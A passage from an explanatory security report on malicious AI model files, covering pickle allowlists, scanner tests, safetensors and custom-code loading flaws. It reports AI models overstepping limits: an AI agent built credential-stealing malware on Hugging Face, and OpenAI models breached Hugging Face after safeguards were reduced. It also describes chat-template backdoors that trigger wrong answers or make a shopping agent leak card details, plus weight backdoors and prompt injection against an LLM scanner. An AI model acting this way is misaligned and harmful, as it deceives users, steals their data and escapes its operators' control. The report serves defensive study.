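Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 models labelled malicious. PickleBall stopped all 84 under every policy, as did PyTorch's list. PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), and PyTorch's list loaded 157 (62.3%). In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) later inspected one of the 84, ran it in a sandbox and concluded that it was harmless, so a tool that stops all 84 has one false positive.

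### Most models need only a few callables

These averages hide a sharp divide between libraries.

| Library | Different callables its models used | Harmless models | Loaded with PyTorch's list | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve libraries, mostly for text | 3 to 5 each | 157 | 157 | 155 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 18 | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 28 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| flair (text) | 34 | 18 | 0 | 17 |
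| YOLOv11 (images) | 63 | 51 | 0 | 15 |

PyTorch's list allowed every model from the first twelve libraries to load and none from the other four. A short list is enough for a model that consists of weights in a standard arrangement. It would be hard to find 157 popular PC programs that a single list could cover without anyone adding an entry.

A list of approved callables for model files is also easier to maintain than a list of approved PC programs. A hash rule blocks each new version of a program until somebody approves it, because the file has changed. A new version of a model normally has different weights but uses the same callables, so the list doesn't have to change. PyTorch's developers can therefore maintain one list for everyone, while each company must decide which programs its staff need. A reviewer can also read a single Python function and check that it can't run other code,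 which is hardly possible for a whole PC program.

Custom classes remove most of these advantages. When a library saves its models as objects of its own classes, the pickle has to import those classes by name, along with whatever they contain. Each library then needs its own list, which has to be updated as the library changes. One PyAnnote model failed under PickleBall because it had been saved with an older version of the library and needed a class that the current version no longer uses.

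YOLO models, which find objects in pictures, caused most of PickleBall's failures to load harmless models. Without them, it loaded 182 of 189, or 96%. Many of the YOLO models referred to a class by a shorter name than the one in the library's source code, so the name didn't match the policy even though the policy permitted the class. Python programmers can rename and rearrange code freely, but a saved model keeps the old names.

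Some custom classes also need callables that a cautious reviewer would reject. Qin and colleagues examined 21 popular models that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe and found no malicious behaviour in any. Most were YOLO models that used an ambiguous function to fetch an object's attribute by name. The training settings that Ohayon and colleagues described use the same function, which is the counterpart of the Windows programs that Microsoft recommends blocking.

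PickleBall reduces the upkeep but doesn't eliminate it. It wrote each library's policy in a median of 14 seconds, and checking a file against the policy added less than 3% to the loading time on average. When one library was updated after the tests, its new policy was about 90% the same as the old one and allowed the same models to load. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. The user also has to trust the library, since its source code determines what the policy permits.

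### Five tools tested on 6,000 models

In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) compared blocklists, allowlists and behavioural detection on the same files. They took 3,000 popular text-generation models from Hugging Face as harmless examples and added payloads to other popular models to make 3,000 malicious ones, 1,000 in each of three classes. In one class, the pickle calls code from a public Python package. In another, it calls code from a separate file that comes with the model. The third class alters a trusted component outside the model file and works only if the victim installs something first.

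| Tool | Harmless models flagged, of 3,000 | Package: caught, of 1,000 | Separate file: caught, of 1,000 | Altered component: caught, of 1,000 | All malicious models caught, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 2,834 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Weights-only loading | 54 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 2,039 |
| ModelTracer | 0 | 907 | 953 | 821 | 2,681 |

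PickleScan and ModelScan caught nothing because their blocklists didn't contain the callables. The researchers had chosen or written these callables themselves, much as the PickleCloak study had looked for unlisted ones, so these results don't show how well the scanners would detect ordinary malicious models. Hugging Face's version of PickleScan marked uploaded examples of the package and separate-file attacks as suspicious because it also has a list of safe callables, but it missed the altered component.

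Weights-only loading stopped every model in the first two classes, because an allowlist blocks any callable that isn't on it, including ones nobody has seen before. An attacker would have to persuade the victim to turn the restriction off, which is plausible because some harmless libraries require users to do so.

PyTorch's list produced 54 false positives, or 1.8%, in Pradhan and colleagues' test, but it refused 38% of the harmless models in Kellas and colleagues' test. The difference in samples explains the gap. Pradhan and colleagues used only text-generation models and left out any that Hugging Face's scanners had flagged. Kellas and colleagues looked for libraries that define their own model classes, which are the hardest case for a fixed list.

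ModelTracer's 319 misses have the same cause as its misses in earlier tests. Its blocklist of system calls doesn't include reading a file and printing the contents, so it missed payloads that did only that. In a smaller test, it also missed some payloads that checked for a virtual machine before doing anything else.

### Trusting a name

The altered component got past weights-only loading because PyTorch's list identifies approved code by name. When a pickle refers to a permitted name, the loader uses whatever the computer has under that name. A path rule on a PC has the same weakness, because it lets any program in an approved location run.

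Pradhan and colleagues found that even the 39 detections were accidental. The loader had rejected those models because of an unrelated feature, and after the researchers adjusted the attack, the loader caught none. They then added a check that trusted components come from where Python normally keeps them. With this check, weights-only loading caught all 3,000 malicious models and still flagged only 54 harmless ones.

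The attack is less alarming than the table suggests, because someone who installs an attacker's software has usually already given the attacker a way to run code, without needing a model. The method might still be useful for hiding what happens next. Pradhan and colleagues found a standard file listing packages to install in only 31 of the 3,000 most popular text-generation repositories, so a request to install something would be fairly unusual there.

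### Why Fickling's results differ so much

Fickling flagged 94% of the harmless models in this test, but passed 99% of those in Trail of Bits' own. As with Ohayon and colleagues' results, the main reason is probably that the tests used different parts of the program. PyPI's *Fickling* describes two separate features:

- **The allowlist for AI models** checks each import while a program loads a pickle. It permits imports from AI libraries that Trail of Bits considers safe.
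- **The general safety check** looks for signs of malicious content in any pickle, whether or not it belongs to a model.

Trail of Bits tested the allowlist, while Pradhan and colleagues ran the general check. Qin and colleagues got a similar result when they ran Fickling with its default settings, and it flagged 99.5% of the harmless models it could scan. They explain that the default list permits only a few built-in callables. Nearly every PyTorch model imports something from PyTorch, so Fickling flags nearly all of them.

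Pradhan and colleagues tested part of this explanation by adding PyTorch's list to the general check. The number of harmless models flagged fell only from 2,834 to 2,374. Almost all of the remaining warnings came from another rule, which examines how the file uses the results of its operations. Fickling gave these warnings a lower severity, so some of the gap comes from counting every warning as a verdict of "malicious".

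The longer list also made Fickling miss all 1,000 models that relied on the altered component, because that component was now on the list. Fickling had caught them before only because it flagged nearly everything. Adding the check for altered components restored the detections.

Trail of Bits' figure of 99% may be somewhat high too. The firm built its allowlist from the imports in 3,000 pickle files from the most downloaded repositories, and its harmless test files also came from public repositories on Hugging Face. The list would probably do worse on models from less popular libraries. Users can add callables for a model that the list blocks, and Trail of Bits offers to review them, which makes the firm an approver much as Bit9 was.

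Another fault in the general check made Fickling report less, so it can't explain the false positives. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2150* (2026) describes how one step of the check marked every import as already reported. A later step should have compared the imports with the allowlist but skipped them all, although each step worked correctly by itself. A dangerous callable from Python's standard library could then pass as "likely safe" if Fickling's separate blocklist didn't contain it. The fault affected all versions up to 0.1.11, including the one that Pradhan and colleagues used.

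Fickling 0.1.12 fixed the fault but still produced false positives. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested that version on artificial files. Fickling flagged all 60 of the malicious groups of files that it could judge, but also all 50 of the harmless groups. The harmless files contained custom objects that a cautious scanner might reasonably report, so the test shows how strict Fickling is more than how it would treat typical models.

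### Using the list to decide what to examine

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, uses PyTorch's list of permitted callables without rejecting every model that goes beyond it. DITTO traces the pickle and filters out the steps that involve only permitted callables. It then uses a language model to assess whether the remaining steps are part of rebuilding a model, based on their arguments and how the file later uses their results. For example, fetching an attribute by name looks harmless if the file uses it to find part of an image detector, but suspicious if it leads to a command.

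Leaving out the permitted steps cut the average record from 2,995 steps to 404. When the researchers kept them all in, false positives rose from 7 to 50, so the allowlist improved the language model's judgement as well as giving it less to process.

They tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, with three different language models:

| Language model | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed |
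|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (the default) | 7 on average | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 3 | 24 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0 |

On the same collection, PickleScan missed no malicious models but flagged 28.7% of the harmless models it could scan. DITTO took about four seconds per model, compared with a fifth of a second for PickleScan. The 24 files that GPT-4.1-nano missed were demonstrations that did no real damage, such as ones that printed a message.

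In a third of the false positives, the default language model labeled the file malicious even though its reasoning described the file as harmless. Users can check such verdicts because DITTO also shows the steps behind them.

A more serious concern is that the attacker writes some of the text the language model reads. Qin and colleagues hid a payload among more than 800 harmless steps and added a false note that it was part of PyTorch's normal start-up. DITTO still reported the payload, but this was a single preliminary test. Because DITTO's code is public and its default language model is open, an attacker could privately try different notes until one worked.

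## Removing code from the file format

Blocklists, sandboxes and allowlists are all ways to judge the code in a model file. That judgment is unnecessary if the format can't hold code. Microsoft had a similar problem with Office documents, which most users thought were just data although they could carry programs. Microsoft didn't introduce a default block until 27 years after the first widespread virus in such documents.

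### Documents that carried programs

A macro is a small program inside a document that automates a task, such as filling in a form. Word ran certain macros automatically when a user opened a file, and in 1995 a virus called Concept used this to spread. Opening an infected file copied the virus into the template that Word uses for new documents, and from there it spread to other documents the user saved. Concept did no damage, and one of its macros contained only a comment saying that the virus had proved its author's point.

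Microsoft added one safeguard after another:

| Version | Safeguard | What still let macros run |
|---|---|---|
| Word 97 | A warning before a document with macros opened | One click |
| Office 2000 | A setting that permitted only macros with a trusted publisher's digital signature | Companies with unsigned macros of their own lowered the setting |
| Office 2007 | New standard formats that can't hold macros, and separate ones that can | Office still opened the formats with macros |
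| Office 2010 | Protected View, which opens files from the internet read-only | A click to leave Protected View and another to enable macros |

Attackers got past the warnings by persuading people to click. They typically wrote in the malicious document that its contents were important and would appear only after the reader enabled macros.

The Microsoft Office formats introduced in 2007 are the closest parallel to safetensors. A document in the new standard format could not carry a macro virus, but attackers sent documents in formats that could. A safe format therefore protects people only if their software also stops accepting unsafe ones.

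In 2022 Microsoft came close to removing code from Office files. Windows marks files that come from the internet, and Office began to block macros in marked documents without offering a button to run them anyway. Microsoft announced the change in February. The Record reported that the company reversed the decision in July after customers complained, then reinstated the block within weeks.

### Fewer macro attacks, but perhaps not fewer attacks

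The email security company Proofpoint counted attack campaigns before and after the announcements. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* gives these changes between October 2021 and June 2022:

| Attachment | Change in number of campaigns |
|---|---|
| Documents with macros | Down about 66% |
| Container files and Windows shortcuts together | Up nearly 175% |
| ISO disk images | Up over 150% |
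| Windows shortcuts | Up 1,675% |
| HTML files | More than doubled, but still few |

Containers such as ISO images and RAR archives let attackers avoid the macro block, because Windows marked the container as coming from the internet but not the document inside it. Attackers could also leave out macros and put a program or a shortcut in the container instead.

These figures don't show whether attacks fell overall, because Proofpoint gives no total. Suppose macro campaigns fell from 100 to 34. If campaigns using containers or shortcuts rose from 20 to 55, the total fell from 120 to 89. If they rose from 40 to 110, the total rose slightly, from 140 to 144. These totals may also count a campaign twice if it put a macro document in a container.

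The block was also not the only cause of the fall in macro attacks. Computer Weekly reports that campaigns with the most common type of macro fell from just under 70 in October 2021 to just over 21 in June 2022, but Microsoft didn't announce the block on that type until four months into this period. Proofpoint quotes Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary, who thought several factors contributed, including closer scrutiny of macros across the industry. With so few campaigns, a single group can also change the totals. For example, the criminals behind the Emotet malware caused a spike in one kind of macro attack in March 2022 and then switched to other files.

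Still, many attackers changed their methods within months. At least ten groups that Proofpoint tracked started using shortcut files after February 2022. If attackers who use model files respond the same way, they will move from pickles to whatever other code comes with a model.

### What safetensors can and cannot store

A safetensors file has a header in JSON, a common text format for structured data, followed by the raw numbers. Here is a header for one small block of weights:

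`{"layer1": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 24]}}`

The header describes a block called "layer1" with two rows of three numbers. Each number takes four bytes (32 bits), so the block fills the first 24 bytes of the data. The loader checks that the sizes agree and copies the numbers into memory. The format limits the header to 100 MB so that a file can't tie up the loader with an enormous header.

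No field in the header can import or call a function. An attacker could write the name of a dangerous function in it, but the loader would treat the name as text. The remaining danger is a bug in the loader.

Trail of Bits therefore reviewed the loader before safetensors became the standard, in work that took two weeks (Trail of Bits, *SafeTensors*, 2023). *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports that the reviewers found no flaw that would let a file run code. They did find that missing checks allowed a file to be valid in two formats at once, and the developers fixed this. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the results allowed Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI, the organisations behind the audit, to move towards making safetensors their default format.

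The audit covered the library that reads and writes the files, but not related services. TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue* reports that HiddenLayer researchers found a way to hijack the service that converted models to safetensors. Such a service normally has to load a pickle to convert it, and loading it can run an attacker's code.

Safetensors also can't describe what to do with the numbers it stores. That doesn't matter for common types of model, because the user's library already contains the necessary code and needs only a settings file. But a model with a new design needs new code, which the developer has to supply separately.

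### How many models still use pickle

Kellas and colleagues measured the use of each format on Hugging Face ten times between January 2023 and March 2025. They counted only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and identified formats by file extension. In the last measurement, 44.9% of these repositories contained a pickle and 21% of the models were available only as pickles. The pickle-only models included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and over 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

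Downloads of pickle models were still rising. People downloaded pickle-only repositories over 400 million times a month, and repositories with both pickle and safetensors files 1.7 billion times. Someone who downloads from a repository with both may load only the safetensors file, so the 2.1 billion total overstates how often people load pickles. The hub also grew from 2,296 to 16,661 repositories above the threshold, so pickle downloads could rise even while pickle's share fell.

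In April 2026 safetensors became a project of the PyTorch Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) calls the format a de facto standard for models with public weights. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says tens of thousands of models use it, which is vague given that the hub has over three million public repositories. Neither announcement gives a share that can be compared with the 2025 figures.

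For large language models, much of the move away from pickle has been to GGUF, which doesn't use it either. In April 2026 Hugging Face had about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files, and Düzgün's scan in November covered 226,310. Model sharing resembles Office after 2007 more than Office after 2022, because safe formats are common but most software will still open the unsafe one. PyTorch does now restrict what a pickle can import. Attackers have had less reason to change methods than the criminals who relied on macros.

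### Python files that come with the model

Some developers supply the code for a new model architecture as Python files in the model's repository. Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads and runs these files if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. The code runs with all the user's permissions, even if the weights are in safetensors format.

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, counted the repositories with such code on five platforms.

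| Platform | Repositories with custom code | All repositories (rounded) | Share with custom code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 2.1 million | 1.7% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 193,000 | 3.2% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 69,000 | 4.6% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

On Hugging Face, the number of new repositories with custom code rose from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. The researchers link the peaks to releases of major open models, which other people then adapt and upload again. The counts are approximate because they rely partly on file names, so they may include repositories whose code isn't needed.

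Custom Python is much harder to judge than a pickle. It can loop, branch and build names while it runs, so tracing it lacks the advantages of tracing a pickle. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the repositories, and none reported anything in the code that runs during loading. These tools mainly scan model files, so the lack of findings is weak evidence that the code was safe.

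Tools for checking source code had the opposite problem. Bandit flagged 2,824 of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its warnings concerned a harmless kind of check that programmers often use. YARA, which searches for byte patterns, flagged 2,562 repositories, and 83% of its matches were for a 3D graphics format. The study didn't establish how many repositories, if any, were malicious.

The main defence is therefore the user's decision whether to allow custom code, as it was when Office users chose whether to enable macros. After reading over 600 developer discussions, Siddiq and colleagues reported that many users thought the setting only let the library read a model's metadata. Example code on model pages includes the setting without a warning, so people who copy it can give permission without knowing it. None of the five platforms runs the custom code in a full sandbox.

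### When the permission check looked at the wrong thing

Even users who left the setting off were not always safe. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, has about 200,000 installations a day. In July 2026 the security company Zafran published flaws in it that let a repository run code without permission. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, explain that Diffusers loaded a model in two stages:

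1. It read the settings file and the list of files, and stopped if they called for custom code that the user had not allowed.
2. It examined the downloaded files again to find the code it needed, and ran it.

An attacker only had to make the second stage find code that the first had missed. In one flaw, the first stage treated a missing file name as a sign that there was no custom code, while the second converted the empty value to text and looked for a file with that name. Another researcher reported three variants, including one in which Diffusers skipped the first stage when loading a model from the user's disk.

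A further flaw depended on timing. Diffusers fetched the settings file and the rest of the repository in separate requests, and an attacker who changed the repository in between could add code after the check. Zaban and Shani put the gap at about 0.3 seconds. If a repository has 10,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, the average number in that gap at any moment is

10,000 × 0.3 / 86,400 ≈ 0.035

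because a day has 86,400 seconds. An attacker would therefore need about 29 changes to catch one user, so the flaw was practical only for someone who controlled a popular repository.

The fix moved the check to the point where Diffusers loads the code. Hugging Face released it on 30 April 2026, six weeks after Zafran's report and three months before the details became public. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) doesn't mention any attacks that used the flaws.

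The Transformers library had similar problems. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* describes a flaw that let a repository run code even with the setting off. Zafran reported another flaw, in which a user who approved one version of the code could receive a newer one. The library printed a warning but still ran the newer code.

These failures resemble the one with ISO images, where Windows marked the container but Office examined the document inside. They are easier to repair than a blocklist because developers can have the same software find the code, check for permission and run it.

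Attackers can also use datasets to run code. In July 2026 an intruder got into Hugging Face's systems with a malicious dataset that ran code in the company's data-processing software. OpenAI later said that its own models were responsible and that it had deliberately reduced their safeguards for an evaluation. Hugging Face found no sign of changes to public models.

### Instructions hidden in chat templates

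A chat template can do harm without running anything dangerous on the computer. It decides what text the model receives, so it can add instructions that the user never sees. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested this by altering the templates in GGUF files and leaving the weights alone. If T is the original template and m the conversation, the altered template produces

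- hidden instruction + T(m), if the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase
- T(m), in all other cases.

When the phrase is absent, the model receives exactly the same text as before, so ordinary testing does not reveal the change. The change took fewer than ten lines, and templates can run to hundreds of lines.

The experiment covered 18 models, with 500 factual questions under each condition. The hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers if the user wrote "please answer precisely".

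| Template | Trigger phrase | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 89.6% |
| Altered | Yes | 14.8% |

With only the phrase or only the altered template, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The wrong answers were fluent. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

The same method worked on AI agents. In four trials with an online shopping agent, the altered template made the agent send the buyer's card details to the researchers' server before completing the purchase normally. In a larger test of agents, the attack succeeded 61% and 69% of the time with two models but only 19% with a third, Qwen3-8B, whose reasoning often covered only the user's task or ran out of space. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models better at following instructions are more vulnerable, but they tested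 older open models and didn't establish a cause.

A separate paper, *BadTemplate* (2026), also uses a template to slip a hidden instruction into a model's input.

Restricting what a template can do on the computer doesn't prevent these attacks. In 2024 developers fixed a flaw that let a template run Python code in one popular program, but these attacks use only the ordinary features of the templating language. Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, and its scanners raised no warning on the example they documented. The researchers informed Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models, but neither committed to a fix. In November 2026 Mir2k used altered templates in a real attack.

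The obvious defence is to compare a model's template with the one its original developer published. Fogel and colleagues think this would flag too many harmless files, because companies often customise templates. But they counted only 3,130 different templates among the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, which suggests that a hub could review each template once, perhaps with help from a language model, and then examine only new ones. This allowlist of exact texts would work even if an attacker disguised the trigger phrase.

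### A campaign that dropped its pickles

On 24 November 2026, JFrog described an attack on Hugging Face by ARTEX, an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had reported other thefts by criminals using ARTEX earlier that month. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent in the Hugging Face attack.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. The agent published a fake version of a Llama model that tried to run code in three ways:

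| Where the code was | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| Custom Python files | The user leaves `trust_remote_code` off |
| Two pickle files | PyTorch's weights-only loading |
| The chat template | The sandbox in which Transformers processes templates, which some other software lacks |

The payload collected passwords and access keys and saved them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, so it didn't need to contact an unfamiliar server. It first ran 14 seconds after the upload, on the agent's machine, apparently because the agent was testing its work. That run published the agent's own OpenAI key and database password.

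Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model. It contained only custom code, with no weights or pickles, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the payload had reached a real victim.

The second model is the clearest example so far of an attacker moving from pickles to the custom code that remains. Moving on from macros took many groups of attackers months, whereas one agent made this move in an afternoon, so defenders may have less time to adapt after they close a route. But this was a single campaign with no known victims, so it doesn't show that attackers in general are giving up pickles. Also, the custom code could run only if somebody allowed it.

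### What the weights have learned

Changing the file format cannot remove harmful behaviour that a model has learned. An attacker can train a model to have a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a certain phrase appears and then, for example, adds a security flaw to the program it is writing. Fogel and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained a model to act as if hidden text preceded the user's message, the same effect that Fogel's team achieved with a template.

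Even a well-disguised file virus consists of instructions that a processor carries out, and an analyst can separate them from the host program. But a backdoor in a model can be spread over many weights that the model also uses for ordinary work. In a safetensors file, those weights are valid numbers in the right places. The file contains no forbidden names or unused bytes, and loading it causes no unusual system calls.

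A tester can test the model's behaviour, but has to find the trigger. If the trigger is any three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possibilities. At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years. A tester can search more cleverly, but a model that passes many tests may still have a backdoor.

Removing a backdoor is also harder than destroying malware hidden in the weights. A backdoor is learned behaviour, so it can survive small changes to the weights for the same reason that the model's useful abilities do. Fogel and colleagues cite a study in which backdoors persisted through safety training.

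For now, attackers have easier options than putting a backdoor in the weights. That requires training and some skill, while anyone who can edit a text file can alter a template. If hubs start to review templates and restrict custom code, training a backdoor will become more attractive to attackers.

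## Combining scanners, reputation and digital signatures

The defences described so far rely on a file's contents or actions. Antivirus firms and software makers also used information from outside the file: what other scanners reported, how many people already had the file and where they got it, and who published it. Model hubs can use the same information, and to some extent already do.

### Ten antivirus engines instead of one

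*CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) moved virus scanning from individual PCs to a central service. A small agent on each PC sent every new program to the service, which scanned it with ten antivirus engines and ran it in two sandboxes.

They tested the ten engines on 7,220 malware samples collected over a year. The newest samples were the hardest to detect. Of the samples at most a week old, the weakest engine detected 39.6%, the two best detected 78.5% each, and the average across engines was 59.6%. Together, the ten engines detected 94.4% of these samples.

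That is a large gain, but much smaller than it would be if the engines made their mistakes independently. In that case, the chance that several engines all miss a sample would be the product of their individual miss rates. Kaspersky and BitDefender each missed 21.5%, so together they would miss 0.215 × 0.215, or 4.6%. The middle column of the table shows the average result of this calculation across all combinations of engines.

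| Number of engines | Missed if errors were independent | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 2 | 16.1% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 0.006% | 5.6% |

Ten independent engines would have missed about one sample in 18,000. The real ones missed one in 18.

The engines evidently missed some of the same samples. Oberheide and colleagues didn't investigate why, but there are two likely reasons. New malware is unfamiliar to every antivirus firm, and malware writers test their files against many products at once, so what they release tends to get past most of them. The choice of engines mattered more than the number. The best three detected 93.6% of the newest samples, almost as many as all ten, while the worst three detected 69.1%, fewer than the best single engine.

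False positives add up too, because each engine flags some harmless files that the others don't. The researchers collected 12 harmless files that at least one engine had flagged, then tested what happened if several engines had to agree before a file was flagged.

| Engines that must agree | Malware missed, whole year | Harmless files still flagged, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 12 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 5 |
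| 3 | 4.8% | 2 |
| 4 | 6.1% | 0 |

Twelve files are too few to give a reliable rate, but requiring engines to agree reduced detection only slightly here because most of the malware was old enough for many engines to recognise.

The central service also kept a copy of every file, so after a signature update it could rescan old files and look up which PCs had run the ones it now recognised. This was useful because McAfee's engine took an average of 48 days to recognise the samples it eventually detected. A hub already stores its files, so it can rescan them in the same way whenever a blocklist grows.

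### Several scanners on one hub

Hugging Face also combines scanners. Pradhan and colleagues list five: ClamAV, VirusTotal, PickleScan, JFrog's scanner and Protect AI's Guardian. They compared the results for four files, each an example of a different attack on pickle scanning. Three of the attacks came from earlier research. PickleScan flagged all three of those files, ClamAV flagged none, and VirusTotal flagged one, which only one of its 77 engines reported. If Hugging Face required at least two of those engines to agree, that file would have passed VirusTotal too.

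Four hand-picked files can't show how often the scanners disagree in general, but the pattern makes sense because general antivirus engines don't check the names of callables. For a pickle, VirusTotal's 77 engines therefore provide much less evidence than 77 independent checks would.

The specialised scanners are better at this task but share blind spots. All four scanners in the PickleCloak study missed 19 of the 22 routes to a hidden pickle. The fourth file in Pradhan and colleagues' comparison, which relied on an altered component outside the model, got past every scanner on the hub. A fifth blocklist would probably add little to four others. A sandbox or an allowlist should add more, because it fails for different reasons.

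### Why most warnings are wrong

Nearly all models on a hub are harmless, so even a very accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Düzgün found five malicious repositories in the November 2026 scan of Hugging Face, which covered 226,310 repositories with GGUF files. Suppose a scanner detects 99% of malicious repositories and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
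| Repositories | 5 | 226,305 |
| Flagged | 4.95 | 2,263 |
| Passed | 0.05 | 224,042 |

The scanner would raise about 2,268 alarms, and only 0.2% of them would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 46,000 harmless repositories.

Five is a lower bound, because the scan may have missed other kinds of attack. But most alarms would still be false if there were many more malicious repositories. About 2% of the alarms would be right with 50 malicious repositories, and about 18% with 500.

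Requiring a second scanner to agree would make alarms much more reliable if the two scanners' errors were independent. With the same error rates, both scanners would flag about 23 harmless repositories and 4.9 of the five malicious ones, so 18% of the flagged repositories would be malicious. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because two blocklists tend to flag the same harmless callables.

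A hub could also check the alarms before it shows them to users. The language-model scanner DITTO took about four seconds per model. At that speed, a second check of all 2,268 flagged repositories would take about two and a half hours. The base rate is a bigger problem for users than for the hub, because users have to decide for themselves whether to believe a warning.

Ohayon and colleagues mention in passing that about 98% of flags on Hugging Face are false alarms, but they give no source or file count. They then cite *Models Are Codes*, the study behind the MalHug scanner, and write that its researchers checked the flagged files by hand and found that none tried to run malicious code. That would make every flag a false alarm, so the 98% figure probably doesn't come from that check.

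Other evidence makes the figure plausible, however. Of the 565 models that static scanners flagged in Ali and Case's test, all but eight (98.6%) were harmless. When malicious files are rare, even a scanner that seldom flags harmless files can have such a high share of false alarms. If one file in 3,400 is malicious, as in the RE-MOAT scan, a scanner that catches 99% of malicious files and flags only 1.4% of harmless ones will be wrong in 98% of its alarms.

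### Judging a download by its history

Reputation systems avoid some of the difficulty of examining files by asking where a file came from and who else has it. Abu Rajab, Ballard and colleagues (2013), in *CAMP*, describe one that Google built into its Chrome browser. When a user downloaded a program, CAMP worked as follows:

1. Chrome compared the web address with a list of known malware sites.
2. It checked whether the site or the program's publisher was on a list of trusted ones. About 70% of downloads needed no further check.
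3. For the rest, it sent Google details such as the web address, the server's numerical address, the file's hash and any digital signature. It did not send the file.
4. Google's server looked up earlier downloads with the same details and answered "benign", "malicious" or "unknown".

For example, if six of the ten downloads from a server were malicious, CAMP stored the counts 6 and 10. It issued a warning if the ratio of such counts passed a threshold. Google ran some of the programs on isolated machines to obtain the counts.

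In mid-2012 CAMP caught about 70% of malicious downloads and wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 98.6%, but a system that never issued a warning would have been just as accurate if one download in 70 was malicious, a rate roughly consistent with the other results.

The base rate affected CAMP too. It received 8 to 10 million requests a day and flagged 200,000 to 300,000 of them. Wrongly flagging 1% of nine million requests would produce 90,000 false warnings a day, or 30% to 45% of all its warnings. The true share may be lower, because Google's analysis missed some malware and counted correct warnings about it as false.

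CAMP caught malware that antivirus engines missed. The researchers used four engines to scan about 8,400 programs on the same day that CAMP flagged them. The best engine flagged 25%, and all four together flagged less than 40%. This comparison favours CAMP because it leaves out malware that CAMP missed, and because the engines had no access to their makers' online services.

One campaign shows why reputation worked. Over about two weeks in 2012, criminals distributed a fake antivirus program from more than 13,000 web addresses, half of which lasted less than seven minutes. They also changed the file about every ten minutes. When the researchers submitted a copy to VirusTotal, only one of 40 engines detected it. But the criminals used just five servers, probably because few defences at the time blocked malware by server. Even before CAMP had any data on those servers, it returned "unknown",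 which was enough to trigger a warning.

### New and rare files from honest developers

CAMP returned "unknown" if Google had never analysed the file, no trusted publisher had signed it, and neither the file nor its site was popular. Chrome warned users about unknown files, which included both new malware from a mutation engine and the first program by an honest developer with a new website.

Abu Rajab and colleagues argue that "unknown" was a strong sign of malware. Of the sites that served unknown files on one day, 74% did not appear in any request the next day, which suggests that criminals had abandoned them. But an honest site with a few downloads a month would disappear from the data in the same way. Google's analysis classified far more of the remaining sites as clean than as malicious. The researchers checked the busiest of the sites classified as clean by hand and found that almost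 all offered dangerous downloads. They did not check the least popular sites, where an honest beginner would most likely be.

Li and colleagues found that most files seen on only one computer are harmless, so rarity alone is weak evidence that a file is malicious. CAMP did better because it combined rarity with other information and checked only downloads, which excludes programs compiled on the user's own machine.

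### Download counts and publisher names

A hub has much of the information that CAMP used. It records when an account was created, what else the account has published and how often people download each model. Users can see some of this too, and probably trust a popular model from a well-known name more than an obscure one.

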